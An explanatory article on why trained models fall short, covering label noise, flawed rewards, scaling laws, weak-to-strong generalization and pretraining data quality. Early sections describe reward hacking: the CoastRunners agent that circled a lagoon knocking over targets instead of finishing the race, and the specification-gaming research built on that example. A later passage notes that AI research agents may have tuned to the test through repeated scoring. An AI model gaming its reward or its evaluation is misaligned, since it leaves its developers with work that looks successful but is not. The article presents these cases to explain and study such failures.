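# Label Errors, Flawed Rewards and Compute: What Makes Trained Models Underperform

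## What does it mean to blame labels or rewards instead of compute?

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training, in which a program shows it examples, scores its outputs, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) to improve the score. If the result is disappointing, the model may have had too few parameters, too few examples, or too little compute, which is the arithmetic that a training run performs. The scoring may also have been at fault, because the labels on the examples were wrong or contradicted each other, or because the model was rewarded for something the designers did not want. These two kinds of problem look much the same from outside, but fixing them requires very different spending.

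A boat-racing agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 is an unusually clear example of a flawed reward. Most people understand the goal of the video game CoastRunners to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

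OpenAI reports no larger run, but it is hard to see how one would have helped. Circling scored higher than finishing, so longer training would have pushed the agent towards the lagoon. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute the problem to the task specification rather than the learning algorithm. They add that a very good algorithm may find a loophole that a poorer one would miss. The remedies OpenAI suggested all change the training signal: imitating human players, adding human feedback on the agent's runs, or inferring a reward from many similar games. The game score used in training is usually called a proxy reward. The true reward is the one the designers would give if they could judge every run correctly.

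### Labels, text and rewards

In supervised learning, each example pairs an input with a label. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) uses photographs of cats and dogs, each labelled "cat" or "dog". The model takes in a photograph and outputs a probability for each label. A loss function measures the gap between that output and the recorded label as a number. The training program works out which small change to each parameter would lower that number, makes those changes, and moves on to more photographs. It never checks the label against the picture, so if a cat is labelled "dog", the changes push the model to give "dog" a higher probability for that photograph.

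Language models are first trained on labels that need no annotators. Given the start of a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the token that comes next in the text serves as the label. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. These labels are in one sense never wrong, because they come from the text itself. But the text can include garbled pages, repeated advertisements and confidently stated falsehoods, and predicting those well lowers the loss just as predicting good prose does.

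Reinforcement learning has no labels. The model produces an output, such as a move, an answer or a program, and receives a reward, which is a single number. Training makes high-reward outputs more likely, but the reward does not specify what a better output would have been. A wrong label comes up in training only as often as it occurs in the dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own examples, so when a bad kind of output earns a high reward, training makes that output more frequent and the scoring error comes up more often. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, the agent presumably discovered by chance that it could score points by circling in a lagoon, and training made this its whole strategy.

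### Random errors, systematic errors and ambiguous cases

An error is random when it depends on nothing except the correct value. For example, an annotator makes random errors if they click the wrong button on one photograph in five, whatever the photograph shows. The label noise, the share of recorded labels that are wrong, is then 20%.

Random errors do less damage than that figure suggests. Diochnos shows that they preserve the expected ordering of candidate models when there are two classes and every label has the same chance η of flipping. A model with true error rate r disagrees with a noisy label either when the model is wrong and the label is right, at rate r(1 − η), or when the model is right and the label has flipped, at rate (1 − r)η. These rates add up to η + (1 − 2η)r. With η at 0.2, a model with 5% true error disagrees with the labels on 23% of cases, and a model with 10% true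 error disagrees on 26%. The better model still disagrees less often, as it will for any η below one half, but the gap has shrunk from five points to three, so it takes more examples to detect.

Systematic errors depend on a property of the input or the output, so they recur. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train and test image classifiers, has a class for the black-footed ferret, an endangered species. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) reports that 98% of the images in that class are wrong. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) relabelled the class's validation images, which researchers use to test models, and found that only one showed the species and 80% showed domestic ferrets. More photographs from the same source would not fix this. A classifier trained on labels like these will call pet ferrets black-footed ferrets, and a larger classifier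 will do so more consistently.

Some cases have no single correct label until somebody makes a rule. Andrew Ng, founder of Landing AI, gives an example from speech recognition in his 2021 letter *Data-Centric AI Development*. If transcribers write the same hesitation as "um" 70% of the time and "erm" 30% of the time, two transcribers picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always writes "um" matches the transcript 70% of the time. The model scores higher than the humans but isn't more accurate in any way that matters. Either spelling is acceptable, so the fault is label inconsistency, in which the same or equivalent cases receive different labels.

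In practice, ambiguity often leads to systematic error. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that hard, ambiguous or degraded inputs are more likely to be labeled wrong, so the errors cluster on particular inputs. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) treats crowd workers' random mistakes as probably easy to fix, and errors on examples that people find hard as the tougher problem. The disagreement over "um" and "erm" looks random if it is spread evenly over the recordings. But if the people who write "erm" happen to handle every call from one region, the model will learn a regional rule that nobody intended.

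Like labels, rewards can have random or systematic errors. A checker that times out on one answer in fifty, regardless of the answer, makes random errors. The CoastRunners score had a systematic error because it gave too many points for one particular manoeuvre every time.

### Where a fault enters the scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss or error from model size, data and compute. The one most people mean comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 language models and fitted

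L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss at the end of training on text, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, a and b are fitted constants. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a model of limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training it for a limited time on a limited sample. These two terms shrink with diminishing returns as N and D grow, while E stays constant. Compute depends on both N and D, since a training run takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations.

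In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the original fit was off because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. Hoffmann and colleagues had built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, to test their prediction. For that model, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, which means a hundred times the compute, would lower the loss to about 1.89.

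A label fault could enter this formula as a cut in the number of useful examples, so that D tokens reduce the loss only as much as a smaller number of clean tokens would. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, model this by adding a quality factor to the data term. They scrambled tokens at random in up to half of their training samples, and a change in the data term alone accounted for the damage, with E and A/N^a unchanged. They used one small model per task, so the result is weak evidence about how noise interacts with model size. More data can make up for a fault that affects only the data term.

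A fault in the labels or rewards could also raise the floor, E. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) calls mislabelled samples in the training or validation data "likely to cause irreducible error", although its experiments on real applications never reached the floor. By the corrected formula, a rise of 0.1 in E would more than cancel any gain Chinchilla could get from a hundredfold increase in compute. However, part of any such floor may be an artefact of measurement. In the two-class case, a perfect model (r = 0) still disagrees with noisy test labels at rate η, so its measured error is 20% when 20% of the test labels are randomly flipped.

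The last possibility is that the model was trained toward a different target from the intended one, and the formula has no term for that. L measures agreement with the training labels. If those labels call domestic ferrets black-footed ferrets, the loss falls as the model gets better at repeating the error, and the curve looks normal. The boat agent's score rose in the same way. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that a fitted power law "does not identify the mechanism by itself" and stays useful only while the data mixture, training method and evaluation remain comparable. A smooth curve is good evidence that more resources are lowering the loss, but it is no evidence that the loss measures the right thing.

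### Where the two positions come from

The case for scale developed between 2020 and 2022. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss depends most strongly on the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the compute, and only weakly on the shape of the network. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. For a tenfold increase in compute, the results favoured a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) concluded instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. As evidence, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, so Gopher's builders had enough compute for a better model but used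 too much of it on size.

The resulting rule of thumb was about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio only minimizes training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers now deliberately train on far more tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

Neither scaling paper argues that data quality is unimportant. Kaplan and colleagues filtered for quality by training on web pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least three, and Hoffmann and colleagues expected large, high-quality datasets to be central to further progress. Their experiments varied the quantity of data while holding its quality roughly constant, so they can show that quantity matters a great deal, but not whether it matters more than quality.

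The opposing position goes back to a talk Ng gave on 24 March 2021. *Data-centric AI* (2023) credits the campaign that followed with popularizing the term "data-centric AI", and contrasts this approach with the usual practice of improving the model while leaving a benchmark dataset unchanged. In a letter on the day of the talk, *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*, Ng wrote that AI systems consist of code plus data, and that teams with a struggling system instinctively try to improve the code when improving the data would often work better. From the start, the claim covered many practical applications rather than all of them, and applied especially to datasets of under 10,000 examples.

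Ng's favourite evidence comes from a steel plant that wanted software to spot 39 types of surface defect. According to *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng* (Ng, 2021), the system was 76% accurate and the plant wanted 90%. Several teams adjusted the model for months without improving its accuracy. Then an engineer from Landing AI worked on the data and passed 90% in about two weeks. One problem was that two labellers had drawn boxes around specks of lubricant in different ways, though neither way was wrong.

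The story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Ng's company sells tools for this work. Only about 30 of the roughly 10,000 images showed the lubricant defect, so those boxes alone can hardly account for 14 points of accuracy, and Ng does not break the gain down. More importantly, the teams that failed had tried new settings and network designs, but nobody tried ten times the data or a much larger model, so the case compares fixing labels with adjusting the model, not with adding compute. Ng also concedes the other side's main point for large datasets, that with a hundred million images a team can feed in noisy data and let the errors average out, so the two camps were mostly describing different situations.

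### What would count as evidence

"Labels explain more failures than compute" can mean at least three things. It can mean that fixing the labels, with everything else held constant, improves the model more than adding compute does. It can mean that engineers who trace failures to their causes find label faults more often than a lack of compute. Or it can mean that a dollar spent on relabelling improves the model more than a dollar spent on compute.

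These can give different answers for the same system. Suppose a classifier has 80% accuracy. Relabelling the whole dataset would raise it to 88%, and ten times the compute would raise it to 84%, so labels have the larger effect. But engineers examined 50 of its failures and attributed 20 to labels and 30 to the model being too small to handle rare cases, so compute explains more of those failures. If relabelling costs $400,000 and the extra compute costs $20,000, compute also buys ten times as much accuracy per dollar. Lower wages for annotators could reverse the cost comparison without any change to the model.

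Each meaning also needs its own kind of evidence. Measuring effects requires controlled experiments that state the size of each change, since comparing "clean labels" with "ten times the compute" is arbitrary. One way to avoid this is to express a data improvement as a compute multiplier, the number of times more compute the old method would need to match it. A count of failures depends on which ones people chose to investigate, and on whether they tested the supposed cause by removing it. Estimates of return on money depend on prices, which change over time.

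However blame is defined, the shares need not add up to 100%, because data and compute interact. Kaplan and colleagues found clean power laws for each resource only when the others were not the bottleneck. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which higher-quality data lowered the best ratio of tokens to parameters, so cleaning the data changes how a team should allocate its compute. Epidemiologists face the same problem when a disease has several causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the fractions of disease attributable to each exposure can sum to more than 100%.

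Suppose a model has 100 failures. Only better labels would fix 30 of them, only a larger model would fix 20, either change would fix another 40, and the remaining 10 need both. Improving the labels alone would remove 70 failures and enlarging the model alone would remove 60, so the two shares add up to 130% because 40 failures are counted twice. An investigator who tested only the labels could truthfully report that label errors account for 70% of the failures, but could not know that a larger model would have fixed 40 of those 70.

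## What do inconsistent labels do as models and datasets grow?

If annotators label similar cases differently at random, more data can make up for it. Suppose a share p of the photographs that look a certain way show cats, and labels flip between "cat" and "dog" at rate η. By the same formula Diochnos uses for a model's disagreement with noisy labels, the share labelled "cat" is η + (1 − 2η)p. If η is below one half, this share is above, equal to or below one half whenever p is. The best guess for each kind of photograph is therefore the same with noisy labels as with clean ones.

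### What random flips cost

The flips weaken the evidence for that best guess. If each label is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and 60% of a group of photographs show cats, the clean labels average 0.2. After 20% of the labels flip, only 56% are "cat" and the average falls to 0.12. Flipping a fraction η of the labels multiplies the average by 1 − 2η, while the scatter of the individual labels stays about the same because each is still +1 or −1. The random error in an average of D labels shrinks as 1/√D, so detecting an average that is 1 − 2η times as large takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels. D noisy labels therefore give about as much evidence as D(1 − 2η)² clean ones.

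Subramanyam and colleagues reach the same formula through the loss function. If η is known, a program can correct the loss on each example. It takes 1 − η times the loss for the recorded label, subtracts η times the loss for the opposite label, and divides by 1 − 2η. On average over the flips, the terms for the wrong label cancel, which leaves the loss for the correct label multiplied by (1 − η)² − η². That factor equals 1 − 2η, so the division removes it. But the division also multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − 2η)², and bringing the variance back down takes that many times as many examples.

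| Labels flipped | What a million labels are worth | Noisy labels that match a million clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 640,000 | 1.6 million |
| 20% | 360,000 | 2.8 million |
| 30% | 160,000 | 6.3 million |
| 40% | 40,000 | 25 million |

These figures are a rule of thumb. When almost every photograph shows a cat, clean labels hardly vary, so flips increase the data needed by a larger factor, though such easy cases need few labels anyway. The data needed rises faster as flips become more common. Relabelling that cut the flips from 40% to 30% would help as much as collecting four times the data, while a cut from 10% to zero would help only as much as collecting 1.6 times the data. A team can estimate its flip rate from how often its annotators agree.

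With more classes, the labels can be far noisier. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) considered errors spread evenly across the wrong classes. They proved that certain neural networks approach the best possible classifier as the data grows without limit, as long as less than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes the limit is 90%, because below that the correct label is still more common than any single wrong one.

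Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) had already come close to that limit in practice in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. If the random labels are spread evenly across the ten digits, about ten of those 100 are correct by chance. Out of every 101 images of a digit, then, about 11 have the correct label and about ten have each of the nine wrong labels. The network still classified more than 90% of test images correctly. This required a larger dataset, and the size of the increase depended on how heavily the random labels diluted the correct ones.

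### Systematic errors change what the model learns

Label errors that depend on the input can do more damage than random ones, even at a much lower rate. Suppose 5% of the photographs show cats at night, and annotators label 70% of those "dog" but get everything else right. Only 3.5% of all labels are wrong. But the most common label for a night-time cat is "dog", so the classifier that best fits the labels calls every night-time cat a dog and gets 5% of all photographs wrong. Flipping 40% of the labels at random instead would add nothing to the best classifier's error.

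A model learns this mistake more exactly from more data. A training set of 1,000 photographs has about 50 night-time cats, 35 of them mislabelled, and a model may miss the pattern and classify them like other cats. A set of a million has 35,000 mislabelled night-time cats, enough for the model to learn which photographs the annotators get wrong. Its actual accuracy on night-time cats then falls as the dataset grows, but its measured accuracy rises if the same annotators labelled the test photographs.

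Here too, a systematic error limits a classifier's accuracy only on the kinds of input where the wrong label is more common than the right one. If annotators mislabelled only 30% of the night-time cats, "cat" would still be their most common label, and a model trained on a large dataset would learn the right answer, though it would be underconfident, giving "cat" a probability of about 70%.

Growing a dataset can also make its labels worse, for instance if a team runs out of careful annotators and turns to cheaper sources. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (Yang, 2025) analyses a simplified transformer, the network design behind most language models. The model's error has a lower limit proportional to the variance of the noise divided by the number of examples. If the variance grows as fast as the dataset, adding data no longer lowers that limit,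 even though the label errors are random.

### When a model memorizes wrong labels

The formula D(1 − 2η)² assumes that a model pools the evidence from many similar examples. A program that labels each new photograph by copying the label of the most similar training photograph relies on a single example. If 20% of the training labels are flipped at random, it copies a wrong label about 20% of the time, however large the training set. Taking the most common label among the 101 most similar photographs would almost always give the right answer, provided they all showed the same animal as the new one. So a model that memorizes individual labels can hit an error floor, even though random errors would average out if it pooled them.

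Large networks can memorize their training labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that networks perfectly fitted random labels assigned to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with no change to the training settings. As the share of random labels approached 100%, test error approached 90%, the error rate of guessing among ten classes.

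*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was a puzzle. On the classical account, a model does well on new cases if it is too simple to fit arbitrary labels. These networks could fit arbitrary labels, but still did well on new photographs when trained on correct labels. The experiment also shows that zero training error is no evidence that the labels are consistent.

Memorized noise does the most harm in models with just enough parameters to memorize it. This happens even in linear regression, where training chooses the weights for a weighted sum of input features. Suppose there are n examples and p weights, the features are independent and normally distributed, and the label noise has variance σ². When n > p + 1, the noise adds σ²p/(n − p − 1) to the expected error. When p > n + 1, many sets of weights fit every label exactly, and if training picks the smallest such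 weights, the noise adds σ²n/(p − n − 1).

For 1,000 examples, that comes to about 1σ² with 500 weights, 9σ² with 900, 10σ² with 1,100, 1σ² with 2,000, and 0.1σ² with 10,000. With exactly 1,000 weights, only one set of weights fits all the labels, including the wrong ones, and its values are usually extreme. With many more weights than examples, training can fit each wrong label by making small changes to many weights.

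Researchers call this pattern double descent, because total error falls as the model grows, rises towards the peak, and then falls again. Around 2019 they also found it in deep image classifiers, most clearly when they had deliberately mislabelled some of the training images. More data can hurt near the peak. For example, noise adds nine times as much error to a regression with 1,000 weights when it is trained on 900 examples as when it is trained on 500. Most large language models are probably far from the peak. In pretraining they are trained on many more tokens than they have parameters, and in fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialized dataset) they usually have many more parameters than examples.

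*Reason to Rote* (2025) suggests why language models can often memorize wrong labels without much harm. The experiments used synthetic tasks, such as four-digit addition with some wrong sums in the training data. Even when a model gave a wrong sum it had memorized, it still computed the intermediate results of the addition, and interfering with that computation also disrupted the memorization. The model stored the wrong sums as slight shifts in neurons that already helped with the arithmetic, so its general method of adding stayed intact. Real label errors are rarely this arbitrary, and a model could learn a recurring error as a rule instead of an exception.

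Repeating the data makes random label noise more of a problem, because each pass uses the same wrong labels and adds no new labels to offset the errors. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) finds that, in a linear model, the effect of a fixed level of label noise need not stay small as the dataset grows. Averaging the predictions of several models does not entirely remove this effect, because they all trained on the same wrong labels.

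### How noise affects a language model's scaling curve

Subramanyam and colleagues ran their scrambled-text experiments on two tasks, translating English into German and predicting the next token of web text. Each task had three dataset sizes and seven noise levels, and they ran every combination three times, making 63 runs per task. In a corrupted translation sample, they blanked out half the tokens. In a corrupted web sample, they replaced half the tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. The quality Q is the share of samples they left alone, which ranged from 1 down to 0.5. They then fitted

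L = E + A/N^a + B/(D^b Q^γ)

The exponent γ was 0.17 for translation and 0.40 for web text. Because both are well below 1, Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that effective data shrinks more slowly than quality.

That conclusion holds only for translation. The denominator of the data term equals (D × Q^(γ/b))^b, so the effective amount of data scales with Q^(γ/b). The fitted b was 0.25 for translation and 0.40 for web text, which makes γ/b about 0.7 and 1.0, respectively. Corrupting half the samples therefore reduced the effective amount of data by about 38% for translation and by half for web text, where a corrupted sample was worth about as much as no sample.

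Even so, scrambled text is much less harmful than flipped labels. In a two-class task, every flipped "cat" label becomes "dog", so the labels carry no information once half of them are flipped. Random tokens drawn from a vocabulary of about 128,000 almost never repeat the same wrong continuation, so the errors do not add up to a competing answer.

The formula may also underestimate the damage from noise in large datasets. Corrupting half the web text raised the loss by 0.30 with 100 million tokens, 0.13 with a billion and 0.09 with ten billion. Ten billion tokens of half-corrupted text still gave a lower loss (3.67) than a billion clean tokens (3.82). But the fitted formula predicts a rise of only 0.05 at ten billion tokens, so the damage shrinks more slowly than it would if noise affected only the data term. Perhaps a model trained on scrambled text learns to assign some probability to random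 tokens, which would slightly raise its loss on clean text however much data it saw. Three dataset sizes are too few to tell whether some of the increase would remain with unlimited data.

The estimate of γ also depends on how well the model is trained. When Subramanyam and colleagues reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, by a factor of 100, the estimate fell from about 0.40 to 0.04. An undertrained model gains little from clean data, so a team with a badly tuned training run could wrongly conclude that label quality hardly matters.

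### Larger models can need far fewer labels

When labels are mostly right, model size can matter much more than the number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to detect things like harmful requests. They used 20 language models from five families and between 32 and a million labels per probe. In one task, probes had to tell false statements from true ones. A probe's error was the chance that it ranked a random false statement and a random true one the wrong way round, so guessing gives an error of 0.5.

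With a million labels, the error on this task fell from 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 for the largest (72 billion). By the fitted law, each doubling in size lowered the floor by about 14%. The number of labels determined how close a probe came to its model's floor. If F is the floor and H is the number of labels that covers half the distance from guessing to the floor, the error with D labels is roughly

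F + (0.5 − F) × H/(H + D)

H fell from 8,200 for the 0.5-billion model to 240 for the 72-billion model, shrinking roughly with the square root of model size across the family. By this formula, about 600 labels on the largest model do as well as a million on the smallest. Buying more labels would not help a team stuck at an error of 0.18 with the smallest model.

The likely reason is that larger models have already learned from pretraining to represent the difference between true and false statements, so training on the labels only has to pick out that difference. The result is strong evidence for scale, but Wu and Wei varied the number of labels, not their error rate. They built the true and false statements by taking a fact from a database and swapping the answer, so few of those labels can be wrong. The labels for another task, judging whether content violates a policy, came from a mixture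 of human votes, listed categories and AI judges. The measured errors on that task were on average 0.016 away from the fitted line, compared with 0.005 to 0.010 on the other tasks, and Wu and Wei suspect that noisier labels are the reason.

### Can a strong model outgrow a weak teacher's errors?

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large models on labels with systematic errors. They trained a small model (the teacher) on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model (the student) on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels. They scored the student by the share of the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if it only matches its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. In an image experiment, the teacher was 56.6% accurate, the student was 64.2% accurate, and the larger model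 trained on correct labels was 74.9% accurate, so the student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points, or 42%.

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, and the results varied a lot by task. On 22 language classification datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. Students recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer.

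A student model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned much of the task in pretraining, and because the teacher's errors are hard to copy. Larger students reproduced those errors less often than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to imitate them. Burns and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment with artificial errors. The kind of error mattered as well as the number, with students doing better when the errors were harder to imitate.

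More training on the teacher's labels reduced this advantage. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's true accuracy often peaked and then fell before the student had gone through the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the peak would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, plain training should make the student copy the teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap.

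In a simulation in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), the outcome depended on the amount of data. With 75 examples labelled by the teacher, the student fitted every label and ended up about as accurate as the teacher. With 2,000, it also overfitted but still did better than the teacher. With 20,000, it outperformed the teacher early in training, then got worse as training continued. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the teacher's quality limits the student and that training for too long makes the student overfit the teacher's errors.

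Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, found a case in which even unlimited data may not help. In their example, a teacher tells cows from camels partly by the background, since cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts. If unusual backgrounds make up the same proportion of the student's data as of the teacher's, the student always beats the teacher given enough examples. If the proportions differ, the student can fail to beat the teacher however many examples it gets, and its advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference.

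For language tasks, Burns and colleagues got the best results by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term did worse than plain training in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), which tested students on text from outside the training distribution. Plain training recovered 11% of the gap for a pair of Llama models and 30% for a pair of Qwen models, while the confidence term recovered only 0.5% and 18%. The most successful method, RAVEN, used three weak teachers and recovered 75% and 86%, although the gap was only about four points of accuracy in each case.

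The gap between teacher and student also seems to matter. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when a 7-billion-parameter model learned from a teacher of the same size than from one with 1.5 billion parameters. The chess results suggest the same pattern. A much larger student could gain more, but it may need better labels to do so.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a team of AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 search for better methods. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the task was to predict which chatbot response people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. But they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so part of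 the 97% may reflect tuning to the test.

The best method also worked for checking mathematics and code, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code, where the student's initial guesses were poorer. A third method, which estimates where the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects those labels, had recovered 78% of the gap in the small experiment. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. The model's preferences between responses, at least as they measured them, were too weak to show which labels needed correcting.

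## How much compute is better pretraining data worth?

Developers improve pretraining text mainly by choosing which pages to train on, since it has no annotators whose mistakes they could correct. Researchers usually express the value of a better selection of pages as a compute multiplier.

### Measuring a compute multiplier

To measure a multiplier, researchers train models on the old text at several compute budgets and fit a curve of loss against compute. They then train a model on the new text and use the curve to find how much compute a model trained on the old text would need to reach the same loss. The multiplier is that amount divided by the compute used to train the new model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses the same calculation in reverse to measure how much removing text on a subject slows a model's progress in that subject.

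Loss falls slowly with compute, so even a small improvement in loss from better data is worth a large multiple of compute. Under the corrected scaling law, if parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion, text that lowered Chinchilla's loss by 0.04 would be worth about 5 times the compute, and text that lowered it by 0.08 about 55 times. A slight error in the fitted curve can therefore change the multiple a great deal.

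The multiplier also depends on how the models are tested. A model trained on tidy text will have a low loss on tidy text, so comparing each model on its own training text would be meaningless. Researchers instead use either the loss on a separate, fixed set of text or benchmark scores, and the two can give different results. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* examines filters that keep the web pages most similar to a small high-quality set. These filters improve benchmark scores but do not necessarily make the model better at predicting the high-quality set.

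### Seven years of text against seven years of recipes

A 2026 experiment compared the progress from better text with the progress from better model recipes, meaning the design of the network and the method and settings for training it. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters picked one published recipe and one public text collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered sample of the web.

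They trained all 49 combinations with 3.16 × 10^18 operations each, and some also at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 to see how scores rose with compute. At each budget they looked for the best balance between model size and number of tokens. They scored the models on OLMES, a group of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

At 10^19 operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text had the same effect as using 12.0 times the compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe had the same effect as using 3.7 times. The two gains looked largely independent, because adding one number for the recipe and one for the text to the average score accounted for 88% of the variance among the 49 scores. The other 12% came from interactions between recipe and text and from noise, which could be considerable because each combination was trained only once.

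Multipliers compound, so it makes more sense to compare them by counting doublings of compute. The newer text was worth 3.6 doublings (12.0x) and the newer recipe 1.9 (3.7x), which makes text about twice as important. The ratio of the two multipliers, 3.24, overstates the text's advantage.

The gains from the new recipe and the new text also overlap. If they compounded fully, changing both would be worth 44 times the compute, but the measured joint gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. If both separate figures start from the 2019 recipe and text, the new recipe was worth 3.7 times the compute with the old text but only about 1.25 times with the new text. Likewise, the new text was worth 12 times the compute with the old recipe and about 4 times with the new one. The new text adds more in either order, but how much more depends on which change gets credit for the overlap.

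The experimenters cautioned that they tuned little besides the peak learning rate, and that their results depend on which recipe and collection they chose for each year. They also noted that the benchmarks favor ordinary English prose. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes computer code, patents and medical papers, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, but a test of coding might have reversed that order.

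The scale is a bigger problem, since 10^19 operations is tens of millions of times less than a frontier training run. Some recipe changes are worthwhile only in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a network design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 at 10^25. Other changes make extra compute usable by stopping large runs from breaking down or letting them use more machines at once, and a small experiment doesn't measure this benefit.

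Small runs may also overstate the value of better data, because a small model has little capacity to spare for junk and training at this scale doesn't exhaust the supply of good pages. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 operations are enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText was large enough to use without repetition.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly concludes that, across the wider record, most of what people call algorithmic progress might really be better data. But there is little public evidence on how much of the progress at the frontier came from data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, November 2026) analysed losses that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss had been falling about seven times faster since early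 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Better text, better training recipes, more compute or a larger share of code in the training data could each have produced this acceleration.

### The same recipe on better web text

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect of training text by fixing the network and training procedure at each of five scales, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. Researchers choose text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens collected from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They train the standard model on that text and test it on 53 tasks. The main score averages results on 22 of those tasks, where 0 means random guessing and 100 means every answer is correct.

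Some of the gains came from mundane work, such as using a better program to extract text from web pages, which raised the score of a model with 1.4 billion parameters from 20.7 to about 24. Li and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to recognize good documents and kept the 10% it rated highest. In a separate comparison at the same model size, this raised the score from 27.5 to 30.2.

The result depended heavily on which documents the classifier treated as good. For language models with 6.9 billion parameters, the best classifier learned from answers to instructions and popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. It led to a score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 for a classifier that learned from Wikipedia and 36.9 for RefinedWeb, a public dataset cleaned by fixed rules. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were little help in choosing useful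 documents.

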